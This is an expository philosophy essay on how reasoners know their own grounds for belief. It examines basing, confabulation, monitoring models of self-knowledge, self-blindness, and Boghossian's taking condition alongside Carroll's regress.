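# How reasoners know their own reasons: the monitoring model and its rivals

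## What is it to know one's reasons for a judgment?

People can usually say why they believe something when asked. How they are able to do so is a question for epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, and for philosophers of mind. It also interests experimental psychologists, who have found that people sometimes sincerely give the wrong reason.

In *Inference without Reckoning*, the philosopher Susanna Siegel describes someone who believes that it rained last night and infers that the streets are wet. Suppose this person is Ruth, who heard the rain but has not yet looked out of the window. When her neighbour asks why she thinks the streets are wet, she answers that it rained last night.

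Ruth's answer is a little ambiguous, because it can be heard as a remark about what made the streets wet rather than about why she believes they are wet. The neighbour was asking about her belief. The two readings are easier to distinguish when the inference runs the other way. A person who sees wet streets and concludes that it rained may well say that she believes it rained because the streets are wet, but nobody supposes that wet streets cause rain.

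### What "why do you believe that?" can ask

Even if the neighbour's question is about the belief, he may be asking for different things. He may want to know what supports the belief that the streets are wet. The rain does, and so does a weather report that Ruth has never read. Or he may want to know which of the available considerations moved Ruth to believe it. Or he may be asking what caused the belief in any way at all, in which case an explanation involving her eardrums would be correct.

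Keeling (2022), in *Believing for a Reason is (at Least) Nearly Self-Intimating*, separates the same three things using the example of a woman who believes it will rain. Grey clouds are a good reason to believe it, and they are also the reason for which she believes it. The processing in her light receptors is a reason why she believes it, but only in the sense that it helps explain how the belief came about. Keeling's other example of a mere cause is a fear of heights that leads a man to believe a bridge is dangerous. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, likewise denies that a belief can rest on a brain process.

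A person's grounds are the considerations that moved her to a judgment. Philosophers also call these her motivating reasons, or the reasons for which she believes. Good reasons that she has but that did not move her are not among her grounds. Bondy and Carter point out in *Well-Founded Belief* that people often have good reasons for a belief but hold it on bad ones, much as they do the right thing for the wrong reason. Ruth might know that it rained but think the streets are wet only because her horoscope promised a damp morning, in which case the rain is not among her grounds.

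Suppose that this other Ruth tells her neighbour about the rain. She confabulates if she sincerely gives a reason that did not move her. Her reply is a good answer to the question about support and is wrong only as an account of what moved her. So we can't tell whether a stated reason was the person's ground from how good a reason it is.

### Basing and inference

Epistemologists call the relation between a judgment and its grounds basing. According to *The Epistemic Basing Relation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they most often analyse it causally: a reason is the basis of a belief if it causes the belief in an appropriate way, perhaps by sustaining it.

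The word "appropriate" is needed because one belief can help cause another without being a basis for it. Alvin Plantinga imagines a man who suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. This rattles him so much that he drops his tea, scalds his leg, and believes that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped to cause his belief about his leg, but he does not base the second belief on the first. Kevin McCain excludes such cases by counting only direct causes as bases. But if Ruth goes on to infer from the wet streets that the bus will be slow, her belief about the rain no longer counts as a basis of her belief about the bus, even though she might mention the rain if her neighbour asked for her reasons. McCain can reply that her belief about the bus still depends on her belief about the rain. Ru Ye instead requires that the reason cause the belief because the person believes that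 it supports the belief. This excludes Plantinga's case because the man does not believe that seeing Sylvia supports his belief that his leg hurts.

Other philosophers doubt that a basis has to be a cause. Keith Lehrer's example is a superstitious lawyer who comes to believe that his client is innocent because of a tarot reading. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that proves it, and he sees that it does, but the crimes are so grisly that the argument alone could not have convinced him. Lehrer thinks that the lawyer knows his client is innocent, and therefore that his belief is based on an argument that did not cause it. Alvin Goldman was not convinced. He thought that if the cards alone fix the belief, the lawyer does not know. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) lists further alternatives to the causal account. On a doxastic account, basing depends on whether the reason seems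 to the person to be a good one. On a dispositional account, it depends on whether she would tend to give up the belief if she lost the reason. Another account appeals to what she would say in defence of the belief.

The choice affects how hard it is to know one's grounds. If grounds are whatever a person would say in her own defence, the Ruth with the horoscope is right about hers as soon as she mentions the rain, and confabulation is almost ruled out by definition, which seems too easy. If grounds are causes, she can be wrong, but it is less clear how she could know them except by inference, as her neighbour would. Keeling gives this difficulty and confabulation as the two main reasons why philosophers doubt that people have any special way of knowing their own reasons.

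On Keeling's own view, a factor is merely a cause, not a ground, if an adult with ordinary powers of reflection is not in a position to learn of it. Siegel holds, to the contrary, that people draw inferences from features they could not identify if they tried. The definition of grounds as what actually moved someone rightly leaves that dispute open.

Inference is forming or holding a judgment on the basis of other things one accepts. For Siegel, its hallmark is that how well justified the conclusion is depends on how well justified the premises are. If Ruth only dreamt that it rained, her belief about the streets is poorly justified too, even if it follows sensibly from her belief about the rain. She can make this inference without rehearsing the step, in words or otherwise.

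### The premise and the link

Ruth's belief that it rained is a first-order state because it is about the world. If she also believes that she believes it rained, that belief is second-order because it is about her own mental state. A belief that she got from one thought to the other is also second-order, because it is about a process in her own mind.

Knowing one's grounds seems to take two kinds of awareness. Premise awareness is being aware of the belief one reasons from, and link awareness is being aware that one drew the conclusion from it. Ruth could have the first without the second. Suppose she is reaching for her boots, thinking about something else, when she notices that she is sure the streets are wet. She heard the rain and knows she believes that it rained. But she supposes that she thinks the streets are wet because she must have heard cars hissing past. In fact no car has passed,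 and she drew the conclusion from her belief that it rained. Ruth knows that she holds both beliefs but is wrong about how they are connected.

Siegel calls someone in this position "response-unaware". The person is not aware of what she responded to and could not become aware of it by reflection, so merely never having thought about it is not enough. Siegel also points out that being unaware of a state entails being unaware of having responded to it, but not the reverse. A person who is unaware of the state may still know that she responded to something.

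Explaining how people know what they believe is therefore only part of explaining how they know why they believe it. A complete list of Ruth's beliefs would include her beliefs about the rain, the wet streets, and perhaps the horoscope, but it would not show which beliefs are based on which. Keeling remarks that even philosophers who think self-knowledge of beliefs is special tend to assume that people learn their own reasons in the same way they learn other people's.

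They deny privileged access to reasons. Privileged access is a way of knowing about one's own states that gives one an advantage over an observer with the same outside evidence. Ruth's neighbour also heard the rain, knows that she heard it, and can see the boots. He would guess, correctly, that she is going by the rain. Ruth's correct answer is therefore evidence of privileged access only if there is reason to think that she would also have been right in cases where he would have been wrong. Privileged access doesn't have to be infallible, since someone can have an advantage over the observer and still make many mistakes.

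Keeling (2018) defends the view that people have a distinctive way of knowing their own reasons, which observers lack. In the later paper, Keeling claims more exactly that someone who believes something for a reason, and who has the relevant concepts and rational capacities, must be in a position to form a justified true belief about that reason. This is weaker than the claim that anyone who believes something for a reason knows that she does. She may be in that position and not make use of it, so a single wrong answer to a neighbour or a psychologist would not refute Keeling's claim.

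### Which kind of awareness?

"Awareness" could mean several things here. Nes observes in *Fore- and Background in Conscious Non-Demonstrative Inference* that philosophers of inference have seldom asked which notion of consciousness suits the premises and which suits the conclusion. Block (1995) draws the distinctions they need in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, which argues that the word "consciousness" covers a number of different things.

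Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as what it was like for Ruth to hear the rain on the roof. Block thinks we can only point to it, because any definition would be circular. He defines a state as access-conscious if its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. He does not strictly require speech, because he wants the definition to include chimpanzees. Self-consciousness is having a concept of oneself and being able to use it to think about oneself. Chimpanzees that see a coloured spot on their foreheads in a mirror and try to wipe it off may have some self-consciousness.

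Finally, monitoring-consciousness is a kind of internal check on one's own states, and Block mentions three forms. The first is inner perception, which is like sensing one's own states. The second is internal scanning, an information-processing notion that even an ordinary laptop satisfies. The third is higher-order thought, in which one is in a state and also has the thought that one is in it. One must reach that thought without observation or inference, because otherwise a man who infers from his behaviour that he is angry would count as consciously angry in this sense.

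Access does not require monitoring, and one of Block's examples brings this out. You are deep in conversation, and at noon you realise that a pneumatic drill is digging up the street outside and has been for some time. In a slightly different version you realise, in addition, that you have been hearing it. From noon on you can reason about the noise in either version. You could decide to shut the window. But only in the version where you think about your hearing do you have a higher-order thought. (Block himself is more interested in the time before noon, when he thinks there was experience without access.)

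The same holds for Ruth's belief about the rain. It can lead her to fetch her boots, keep her from hanging out the washing, and serve as a premise in reasoning about the streets. None of this requires her to have a belief about that belief. Even when she says "it rained last night", she reports only the weather. She goes beyond access when she offers this as her reason.

Information can also affect an answer without being accessible. Patients with blindsight, who have damage to the primary visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of the visual field. Yet some guess reliably whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Information about the line's orientation helps produce the guess, but the patient cannot use it as a premise or cite it as a reason.

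Psychologists use "monitoring" in a particular sense. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) distinguish object-level processes, such as remembering, classifying and deciding, from meta-level processes, which assess how the object-level processes are going and allocate effort to them. Such an assessment might indicate only that the thinking is going well, without identifying what a conclusion was based on. It also need not be conscious. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone who stops thinking about a problem and later finds that the solution comes to her. She must have continued thinking about it unconsciously, and must have monitored the steps for relevance without knowing it. So even if some process monitors Ruth's reasoning, she may not be aware of that reasoning herself.

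The monitoring-consciousness model of reasons, or monitoring model for short, therefore has to make a more specific claim. It holds that Ruth knows her grounds because she has a second-order representation of her belief about the rain and of her inference from it to her conclusion about the streets, and can draw on that representation when she answers. The name is a convenient label for a family of views. Kriegel (2007), in *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, uses "monitoring" for theories of what makes a mental state conscious, which is a different question. One could accept the monitoring model of reasons and reject all of those theories. Block is willing to call monitoring a kind of consciousness and objects only to identifying experience with it.

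Asking Ruth how her knowledge of her reasons seems to her will not help much. According to *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, the awareness that makes a state conscious must seem immediate to the subject, but it may still come from an inference she does not notice. If awareness of reasons is like that, Ruth's impression that she simply knows why she believes something is compatible with almost any account of how she knows it.

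Ruth's mistakes would be better evidence, because the accounts predict different mistakes. If she has a monitoring mechanism of the kind that Nichols and Stich, in *Reading One's Own Mind*, propose for self-awareness in general, it could break down and spoil her reports about herself while her understanding of other people stayed intact. If she finds her reasons by considering the facts, she should err towards good reasons, and cite the rain when her actual reason was the horoscope. If drawing a conclusion for a reason already includes awareness of doing so, she should be sincerely mistaken only when she did not draw the conclusion for a reason at all, or has since forgotten or misdescribed how she drew it. Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, suggests that a reasoner appreciates through a feeling that her conclusion follows. Someone with only that feeling to go on might be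 confident that her reasoning was sound and still name the wrong premise. Peter Carruthers argues in *How we know our own minds* that people learn their own attitudes by swift, unconscious self-interpretation. If he is right, and people learn their reasons in the same way, Ruth should tend to be wrong about her reasons in the same cases where her neighbour would be.

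## How could monitoring one's own beliefs reveal one's reasons?

On the monitoring model, some mechanism or further thought in Ruth represents her belief that it rained, and she draws on that representation when she answers her neighbour. To say why she thinks the streets are wet, she also needs representations of her belief about the streets and of her inference to it from her belief that it rained.

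Philosophers have worked out the first two steps in detail, but mostly in theories of what makes a mental state conscious, and many of their examples are perceptions and pains. It takes some work to see how much of what they say applies to reasons.

### Four kinds of monitor

Nichols and Stich offer the most explicit mechanism. They picture a person's beliefs as representations in a "Belief Box", alongside a "Desire Box" for desires. Being in the Belief Box just means having the causes and effects typical of beliefs, not being in a particular place in the brain. An inference mechanism derives new beliefs from the ones already there. They add a monitoring mechanism to this familiar picture. It copies a representation from the Belief Box, embeds the copy in the schema "I believe that ___", and puts the result back in the box. If Ruth's box contains "it rained last night", running the mechanism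 on that belief adds "I believe that it rained last night". They think such a mechanism would be trivial to build, and it needs no understanding of what beliefs are.

Opponents of Nichols and Stich think that people learn their own mental states by using a theory of mind, a body of information about psychology that they also use to understand others. Nichols and Stich reply that people can report their thoughts accurately even when they sit still and their behavior gives an observer no evidence of what they are thinking. In one experiment, Hamilton and Sanford showed people two letters, such as R and P, and asked whether they were in alphabetical order. People said afterwards that they had run through a stretch of the alphabet, and their reaction times correlated with the number of letters they recalled going through. They could hardly have learned this by watching their own behavior. An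 opponent might say that people can also use the theory of mind with direct access to their own mental states, but Nichols and Stich point out that the theory would then be unnecessary.

David Armstrong and William Lycan compare monitoring to perception. Armstrong's example is a driver who "comes to" after some miles with his mind elsewhere. He must have seen the road or he would have crashed, but he was not aware of seeing it. On an inner-sense theory, no second, internal sense was scanning his visual states. Lycan describes the scanning as attention to one's own states, and holds that one can largely control this attention. So Ruth would turn her attention inward and find her belief that it rained.

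The comparison with perception is strained when a reasoner monitors her own beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia article *Higher-order theories of consciousness* defines inner sense by its fine-grained, non-conceptual output, which suits the experience of a shade of red better than a belief about the weather. In a survey also called *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, David Rosenthal and Josh Weisberg object that perceiving always involves mental qualities, and that there seem to be no extra qualities by which one perceives one's own states. An inner-sense theorist who gives up these qualities is left with attention and a judgment.

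In *Consciousness and its function*, Rosenthal (2008) holds that Ruth's belief is conscious when she has a separate thought that she believes it rained. She rarely notices this higher-order thought, because it would be conscious only if she had a third thought about it. The theory fits well with how people report their beliefs. An assertion expresses a thought with the same content, so "it rained" expresses Ruth's thought about the weather and "I believe it rained" expresses her thought about her belief.

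Kriegel objects to making the monitor a separate state. If Ruth's belief has to cause another state before she is aware of it, then a process, however brief, comes between the belief and her awareness, which seems immediate. (Rosenthal can answer that it only has to seem immediate.) Kriegel instead makes the awareness part of the conscious state. He thinks the state has two parts, one of which represents the other, and that a cognitive process binds them together somewhat as bonds join atoms into a molecule. He prefers this to the simpler view that the state represents itself, because on the usual naturalistic accounts a representation stands in a causal relation to what it represents, and a state can't cause itself. On his view, Ruth's conscious belief about the rain would include her awareness of having it.

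### What would detect the link?

So far Ruth has only premise awareness. If the monitor also represents her conclusion, she gains "I believe that the streets are wet", but to answer her neighbour she needs something like "I believe that the streets are wet because I believe that it rained". A mechanism that copies beliefs cannot produce this, because her inference went from a belief about rain to a belief about streets, and neither belief is about the step between them.

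Nichols and Stich distinguish detecting a mental state, which is attributing it to someone, from reasoning about it, which is using information about someone's states to work out further facts about her mind or behaviour. They propose a special mechanism only for detecting one's own states. People have to reason to work out where a belief came from or what it brought about, and they use the same theory of mind whether the belief is their own or another person's. So on this theory, which is the best-specified monitoring theory, Ruth detects her two beliefs and then infers the connection much as her neighbour would, with the only advantage that she has a better list of her beliefs to work from.

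They find support for this in studies of young children by Alison Gopnik, Daniela O'Neill and their colleagues. The children learned what was in a drawer by looking, being told, or inferring it from a simple cue, and the experimenters then asked how they knew. Three-year-olds often said they had seen an object when someone had told them about it, and they made similar mistakes about how other people knew. Four-year-olds tended to get both right. Heinz Wimmer and colleagues instead asked three-year-olds whether they knew what was in a box and whether another child did. The children answered well about themselves but significantly worse about the other child.

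The second result is weaker evidence for a monitor than it looks, since a child can answer "do you know what is in the box?" by seeing whether she can say what is in it. The drawer studies are more telling, because if three-year-olds had a mechanism that tracked where their beliefs came from, we would expect them to do better about themselves. But they might have the record and be unable to use it, and learning something from another person differs from inferring it from one's own beliefs.

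Of the other versions of the model, the one based on higher-order thoughts is the most flexible, because a thought can have any content, including that one believes one thing because of another. But it is hard to say what would make Ruth have that thought when it is true. Rosenthal says that when our thinking is conscious, we notice the rational ties among our thoughts. But the Ruth who relied on her horoscope also knew that it rained, so she could notice the same tie and give the wrong reason for her belief.

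Rosenthal also suggests that higher-order thoughts arise because people are so used to treating "it's raining" and "I think it's raining" as interchangeable that the thought expressed by the second tends to accompany the first. This explanation does not extend to "it rained, so the streets are wet" and "I think the streets are wet because it rained", since these are not interchangeable. Ruth can sincerely offer the first as a good argument even if her own belief that the streets are wet rests on the horoscope.

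An inner sense would have to perceive one belief giving rise to another. A person attending to the two beliefs might notice one after the other, but that would show only their order. Order is enough in Hamilton and Sanford's experiment, because the method is running through the alphabet. But Ruth may have had an idle thought about passing cars just before she reached her conclusion, so order alone would not reveal her reason.

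On Kriegel's view, each of Ruth's conscious beliefs would include awareness of itself, but that would not make her aware of how the beliefs are related. He could add to his theory that her belief about the streets also includes awareness of having come from her belief about the rain. This would bring him close to the view that drawing a conclusion already includes awareness of doing so.

A monitoring theorist who wants link awareness would therefore do best to add a second mechanism, which takes its input from the inference mechanism instead of the Belief Box. Whenever Ruth derived one belief from another, it would record which came from which, much as a spreadsheet tracks which cells a total depends on. But the mechanism would have to record only inferences, not other ways that one belief can cause another. Otherwise, in Plantinga's example, it would record the sight of Sylvia as the scalded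 man's ground for believing that his leg hurts. If Boghossian is right that a reasoner must take her premises to support her conclusion, the mechanism could perhaps check for that. The proposal is coherent, but Nichols and Stich give no evidence that people have such a mechanism, and they assume that people don't when they discuss source questions.

### Does monitoring help anyone to think?

If people needed to monitor their thoughts to reason well, it would be less surprising if they could also keep track of their reasons. Armstrong believed they do need to. He thought we must be aware of our current mental state to know what to think next, just as we must perceive our surroundings to act in them. Edmund Rolls claims more specifically that finding the faulty step in a long chain of inference requires higher-order monitoring of the steps.

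Rosenthal thinks that thinking can largely be rational without the thinker being aware of her thoughts. Thoughts tend to cause one another in ways that fit their contents, as when the thought of a favourite food causes a desire for some and then thoughts about where to get it. On his view, rationality consists in this fit, and a thought has the same content whether or not anyone is aware of it. If Ruth believes the streets are wet but looks out and sees that they are dry, she can give up the belief without first thinking of it as one of her beliefs. Even if some higher-order process detects the conflict, it need not represent her as believing anything in particular.

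He also appeals to experiments on consumer choice by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues. People made more satisfactory choices after conscious deliberation when the choice was simple, but chose better without it when the choice was complex. These experiments are narrow evidence about reasoning in general, since choosing among products is not much like checking a proof. Rosenthal and Weisberg's reply to Rolls is also thin. They say that the causal ties among the steps could arguably be enough to locate an error without any monitoring, but they do not describe how.

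Seli (2012), in *The utility of conscious thinking on higher-order theory*, agrees with Rosenthal that representing one's thoughts does not make one better at drawing conclusions from them. Unlike Rosenthal, Seli thinks it is still useful, because it allows one to reason about the thinking itself and so exercise some control over it. For example, someone who judges that she is getting nowhere with a problem can put it off until later, when it may go better. To make that judgment, she has to represent herself as working on the problem. Seli thinks complex thinking tends to be conscious because checking one's progress is most useful then. This explains the correlation between complexity and consciousness without supposing that awareness improves the inferences, so it is compatible with Dijksterhuis's results.

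The argument is reasonable, but this sort of control doesn't require knowing one's reasons. Ruth can stop puzzling over whether the bus will be late without knowing which of her beliefs have been guiding her. She would have more use for a record of the links between her beliefs if she found out she had only dreamt the rain. On Rosenthal's view, her belief about the streets might fade along with its premise. But if it lingered, it would help her to know that it came from her belief about the rain, because she could then ask whether she had any other reason to keep it.

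### Could a rational person be blind to her own beliefs?

Sydney Shoemaker's objection to perceptual models of self-knowledge applies to any monitor that is separate from what it monitors. A self-blind person is rational and understands what beliefs are, but can learn about her own beliefs only in the way that other people can learn about them. Shoemaker argues that self-blindness is impossible. But if Ruth's monitor is a separate mechanism, self-blindness would be possible, because the monitor could be missing while the rest of her mind worked normally, just as a rational person can be colour-blind.

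Part of Shoemaker's case, as Rosenthal reports it, concerns changes of mind. Ruth's beliefs and desires can make it rational for her to put on her boots, but they don't make it rational for her to change those same beliefs and desires. For that, Shoemaker thinks, she needs second-order beliefs about what she believes and wants, and a desire for her beliefs and desires to be consistent. Someone without such second-order beliefs could not rationally adjust her thinking, so she would lack rationality as well as self-knowledge.

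Rosenthal rejects the claim about adjustment. He says that people often correct their reasoning without consciously monitoring it, and that when they do rehearse the steps, the process is slow and awkward. If he is right, this argument does not rule out self-blindness.

Christopher Peacocke accepts that self-blindness is impossible but explains it differently, as Speaks (2004) sets out in *Peacocke on self-knowledge, consciousness, and concept-possession*. Someone who saw nothing compelling in the step from "p and q" to "p" would not have the concept of conjunction. Similarly, to have the concept of belief, a person must find it compelling that she believes something when she consciously judges it to be so. A person with no direct access to her beliefs would therefore lack the concept, and would not count as self-blind. Peacocke does not appeal to inner perception, because he thinks the conscious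 judgment is itself a reason to ascribe the belief. But a monitoring theorist can borrow his explanation by saying that the monitor takes a thinker from the judgment to the ascription.

It would be awkward for Nichols and Stich to borrow it, because they think some people have a damaged monitor and an intact theory of mind. They suggest this is true of some people with schizophrenia who experience their own thoughts or actions as alien. Frith and Corcoran found that patients with such symptoms answered questions about other people's minds quite well. Russell Hurlburt asked four patients with schizophrenia to write down what they were experiencing whenever a beeper sounded, and two could not do it while they had symptoms. Three adults with Asperger syndrome did better at the task than the researchers had expected, although one reported no inner experience at the beeps.

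These numbers are tiny, and someone who is acutely ill may fail at a writing task for many reasons. Shoemaker could also say that the patients are not the fully rational people his argument is about.

Even if he is right about this, it doesn't follow that people know their grounds. A rational Ruth might know all her beliefs directly and still have to work out how they are linked, as Keeling's opponents think everyone does.

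### Misfiring monitors and spectators

If the monitor is separate from the belief, it may misrepresent the belief, or represent one that isn't there. In an encyclopedia article of April 2026, also called *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, Rosenthal replies that higher-order theories do not imply that such errors occur, and that a theorist could stipulate that they never do, though he prefers to accept them. In change blindness, people fail to notice an obvious change in something they are looking at, and they may seem to themselves to see the old feature even though their visual system has registered the new one. Rosenthal says that consciousness is a matter of how one's mind appears to one, and that appearances sometimes differ from what is going on.

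This is a fair defence of a theory of consciousness, but it does little to support the monitoring model of reasons. If it only appears to Ruth that she reasoned from the rain, her answer is a confabulation. The monitoring theorist should say that a fallible monitor can give knowledge when it works, as fallible eyesight does. Whether it gives knowledge depends on how reliably the beliefs and the links lead to accurate thoughts about them. Putting the monitor inside the state would not remove the risk of error because, as Rosenthal and Weisberg point out, one part of a state could still misrepresent the rest.

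The copying mechanism is less vulnerable to this problem because its output contains the content of the belief. But Nichols and Stich allow that the theory of mind can also produce representations of the form "I believe that p", and that these may conflict with the monitor's output. They use this to explain why young children who have found pencils in a candy box often mistakenly say that they thought there were pencils in it all along. On their account, the monitor did record the earlier belief, but the memory is weak and the child's immature theory of mind overrides it.

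Without independent evidence, that explanation would be suspiciously convenient. They cite a study by German and Leslie in which children hid a biscuit and later looked for it where they had put it, though it was no longer there. Some then watched a video of their own search, while others watched another child in the same situation. Those who saw themselves were much more likely to say that the searcher had been mistaken about where the biscuit was. The video seems to have revived a memory that the children had only in their own case.

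A different complaint is that even a perfect monitor would make Ruth a spectator of her own mind. She would know her beliefs as a doctor knows a patient's symptoms, and Richard Moran would say she is alienated from those beliefs. Monitoring theorists can answer the simplest form of this complaint because, unlike the man who infers from his behaviour that he is angry, Ruth thinks about the rain and does not notice any higher-order thought.

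This explains why Ruth does not feel like a spectator, but it does not fully answer the complaint. Learning that one has a belief leaves open whether to keep it, whereas in answering "because it rained" Ruth seems to endorse the rain as a good reason. The monitoring theorist can reply that this commitment belongs to her first-order reasoning, and that the monitor explains only how she knows about it. On this account, a monitor could equally well present her with a ground she thinks is silly, such as the horoscope, but a theory should allow for this because people do sometimes notice that they believe things for reasons they think are bad.

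### What mistakes should one expect?

Whether monitoring one's beliefs can reveal one's reasons depends on whether the monitor also detects links between mental states. On Nichols and Stich's theory it does not, so people should be good at saying what they believe but prone to error about why. Nisbett and Schachter told people that a pill, actually a placebo, would cause palpitations and butterflies in the stomach. After taking it, people were willing to tolerate stronger electric shocks, but most denied that what they had heard about the pill had made any difference. Nichols and Stich interpret this as people knowing what they believed about the pill but being wrong about the belief's effect. An observer with the same beliefs and theory of mind should tend to make the same mistake.

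If people have a mechanism that records links between beliefs, Ruth should be better than her neighbour at identifying her reasons, even when he has a complete list of her beliefs. The difference should be clearest when two of her beliefs support the conclusion equally well but only one of them led her to it. Her mistakes should mostly be gaps and mix-ups that become more common with delay or distraction, and they should not favour respectable reasons. A reminder of the occasion should help her more than him. Damage should also be able to remove her knowledge of her reasons without affecting her knowledge of her beliefs or her understanding of other people. The clinical cases that Nichols and Stich describe do not show this, since they concern the detection of thoughts, intentions and experiences. If Rosenthal is right about how awareness can misrepresent, Ruth's mistakes may seem just as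 immediate to her as her correct answers.

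## Must a reasoner be aware that the premises support the conclusion?

A mechanism that recorded Ruth's inferences would have to distinguish them from other cases in which one of her beliefs causes another. Paul Boghossian thinks the difference lies in how the reasoner regards her premises. If he is right, some appreciation of one's reasons may be part of inferring itself.

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes a habitual depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having so much fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. We can suppose that the first thought directly causes the second, so McCain's restriction to direct causes would not exclude the case. But the man doesn't infer the second thought from the first. According to Boghossian, this is because he doesn't take the first to support the second.

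Boghossian's taking condition makes two requirements. Someone who infers must regard her premises as supporting what she concludes, and this must be why she concludes it. The Ruth who relied on her horoscope does not meet the second requirement. She would agree that overnight rain is a good reason to think the streets are wet, but she did not reach her belief because of that.

Boghossian also says he is interested in reasoning in which a person knows, or at least "can become aware" of, why she is going from one belief to the next. Siegel calls this the self-awareness condition. It concerns what Ruth can find out about her own thinking, while the taking condition concerns how she regards the rain and the streets. Only the self-awareness condition implies that people can know their grounds, because Ruth might take the rain to support her conclusion, and draw it for that reason, without being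 able to discover that she had done so.

### Why accept the taking condition?

Two simpler ways of excluding the depressive fail. We can't exclude him on the ground that his thoughts are not connected by what they are about, because the thought of fun brings on the thought of suffering. We also can't exclude him on the ground that his premise does not support his conclusion. People often infer things from premises that don't support them, and we could not accuse them of reasoning badly if they were not reasoning. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, concludes that something like the taking condition is the only obvious candidate left.

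Boghossian also supports the condition with a remark by Ulf Hlobil, who points out how strange it would be to say "It rained last night; therefore the streets are wet; but that is not a good inference". On Boghossian's view, the last clause clashes with the rest because it denies what the speaker took for granted in saying "therefore". The clash is hard to explain if inferring is only a matter of one belief producing another. The condition would also explain why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but an ordinary person cannot see that without the proof.

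Boghossian's main argument is about responsibility. We criticise people for reasoning badly, but not for the associations that happen to occur to them, and he thinks this makes sense only if inferring is something a person does. Inferring would clearly be something a person does if it involved taking the premises to support the conclusion and drawing the conclusion because of that, though he does not claim that this is the only way it could be.

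The argument from Fermat's theorem seems weaker than the others. Perhaps the only reason nobody can infer the theorem from the axioms in one step is that nobody is disposed to. Boghossian replies that a creature could be wired to make that move and would still not be inferring, but someone who doubts the taking condition may not share that intuition.

### Carroll's regress

The obvious way to understand "taking" is as believing. Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) raises the classic difficulty for this view. In Ruth's case, it goes as follows.

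1. Ruth believes p, that it rained last night, and infers q, that the streets are wet.
2. Suppose that anyone who infers must believe that her premises support her conclusion. Then Ruth must also believe S1, that p supports q.
3. Suppose that S1 contributes to her conclusion in the same way as p does. Then S1 is a further premise, and Ruth is really inferring q from p and S1 together.
4. By line 2, she must believe that these premises support her conclusion. So she must believe S2, that p and S1 together support q.
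5. By line 3, S2 is a premise as well. So she must believe S3, that p, S1 and S2 together support q.
6. The same applies to S3 and to every belief after it. Ruth must have all of these beliefs before she can conclude anything, and there is no last one.

Ruth would need a great many beliefs, and adding S1 would also bring her no closer to the conclusion. If she needs a belief about support to get from p to q, then she needs another to get from p and S1 to q.

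The natural response is to reject line 3 and say that Ruth's belief about support is not a premise, but then we need to explain what it does. Boghossian considers calling it a background condition of the inference. He objects that a premise differs from a background belief because one bases one's conclusion on the premise, and an account of inference is supposed to explain basing. Valaris, in *Reasoning and Regress*, considers the suggestion that Ruth's belief about support merely enables her belief about the rain to cause her conclusion. But beliefs often cause other beliefs without such help, as the depressive's do. We could refuse to call it reasoning unless the extra belief is present, but that would only be a decision about how to use the word "reasoning".

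The belief that the premises support the conclusion might be second-order, meaning that it is about the reasoner's own judgments. I would believe that my judging that it rained supports my judging that the streets are wet. Boghossian rejects this version for two reasons. First, Ruth's reason is that it rained, not that she judges that it rained. Second, children can reason without such sophisticated thoughts. Luke, a child playing hide-and-seek, sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. He thinks that Drew would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke seems unlikely to be thinking about his own judgments.

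Most philosophers who require a connecting thought give it a simpler content. Nes, in *Sense of Natural Meaning in Conscious Inference*, lists proposals on which the thought is that the premises are good reasons for the conclusion, that they support it, or that they imply it. Such a thought can be about rain and streets without also being about the reasoner's mind. If one of these proposals is right, Ruth could satisfy the taking condition without any second-order belief.

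### Taking without noticing

In 2012 Boghossian thought that taking the premises to support the conclusion could be neither a belief nor an intuition. By *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018), he thought the regress could be answered by treating two problems separately. The first is how a person gets into the taking state without a further inference. He answers that in simple cases she just has a vivid impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The second is how the taking state leads her to the conclusion without a further inference. He compares her to a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. The intention controls the player's strokes without her having to infer from it which stroke to play as each ball arrives.

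Boghossian thinks Ruth tacitly takes her premises to support her conclusion, without noticing that she does. Similarly, someone learning to unlock a phone follows explicit instructions at first. Later, her grasp of them guides her thumb while she thinks about something else, and she can usually recall them if the phone fails to respond. Boghossian conjectures that children acquire a rough idea of one thing following from another at around three or four, when they learn to distinguish appearance from reality, but he admits that he doesn't know the empirical literature.

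The tennis example is a good one, but it may support the opposing view equally well. If a general intention can control a stroke without any inference, and without a further thought that the intention supports the stroke, then perhaps Ruth's belief about the rain could lead her to her conclusion in the same way. Valaris raises this kind of objection to any view that adds an extra state between premises and conclusion. The phone example is less convincing, because the phone's owner once learned the instructions explicitly, whereas Ruth probably never learned to draw conclusions from her beliefs in that way.

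It is also hard to tell when a tacit taking is present. If we asked Ruth, we would expect her to mention the rain, while the depressive would presumably deny that his fun shows anything about suffering. Boghossian accepts that such answers may be very good evidence of a person's reasons, but he denies that they make something a person's reason, since a reason must have helped cause the belief. He is surely right, but this means that a tacit taking might be present in someone who would give the wrong answer.

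### Taking as a disposition

John Broome describes reasoning as applying a rule to the contents of one's attitudes to construct a new attitude. Ruth would apply a rule that takes her from "it rained" and "if it rained, the streets are wet" to "the streets are wet". Someone who follows a rule already treats its conditions as a reason for the next step, so the account seems to satisfy the taking condition without any extra belief.

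The regress comes back if Ruth has to consult the rule. She would have to recognise that her premises fit it and infer what to do, and on this account that inference would require another rule. A dispositional reading of Broome's account avoids this by saying that Ruth follows the rule simply because she is disposed to form the conclusion when she considers premises of the right kind. Taking the premises to support the conclusion is then just having this disposition.

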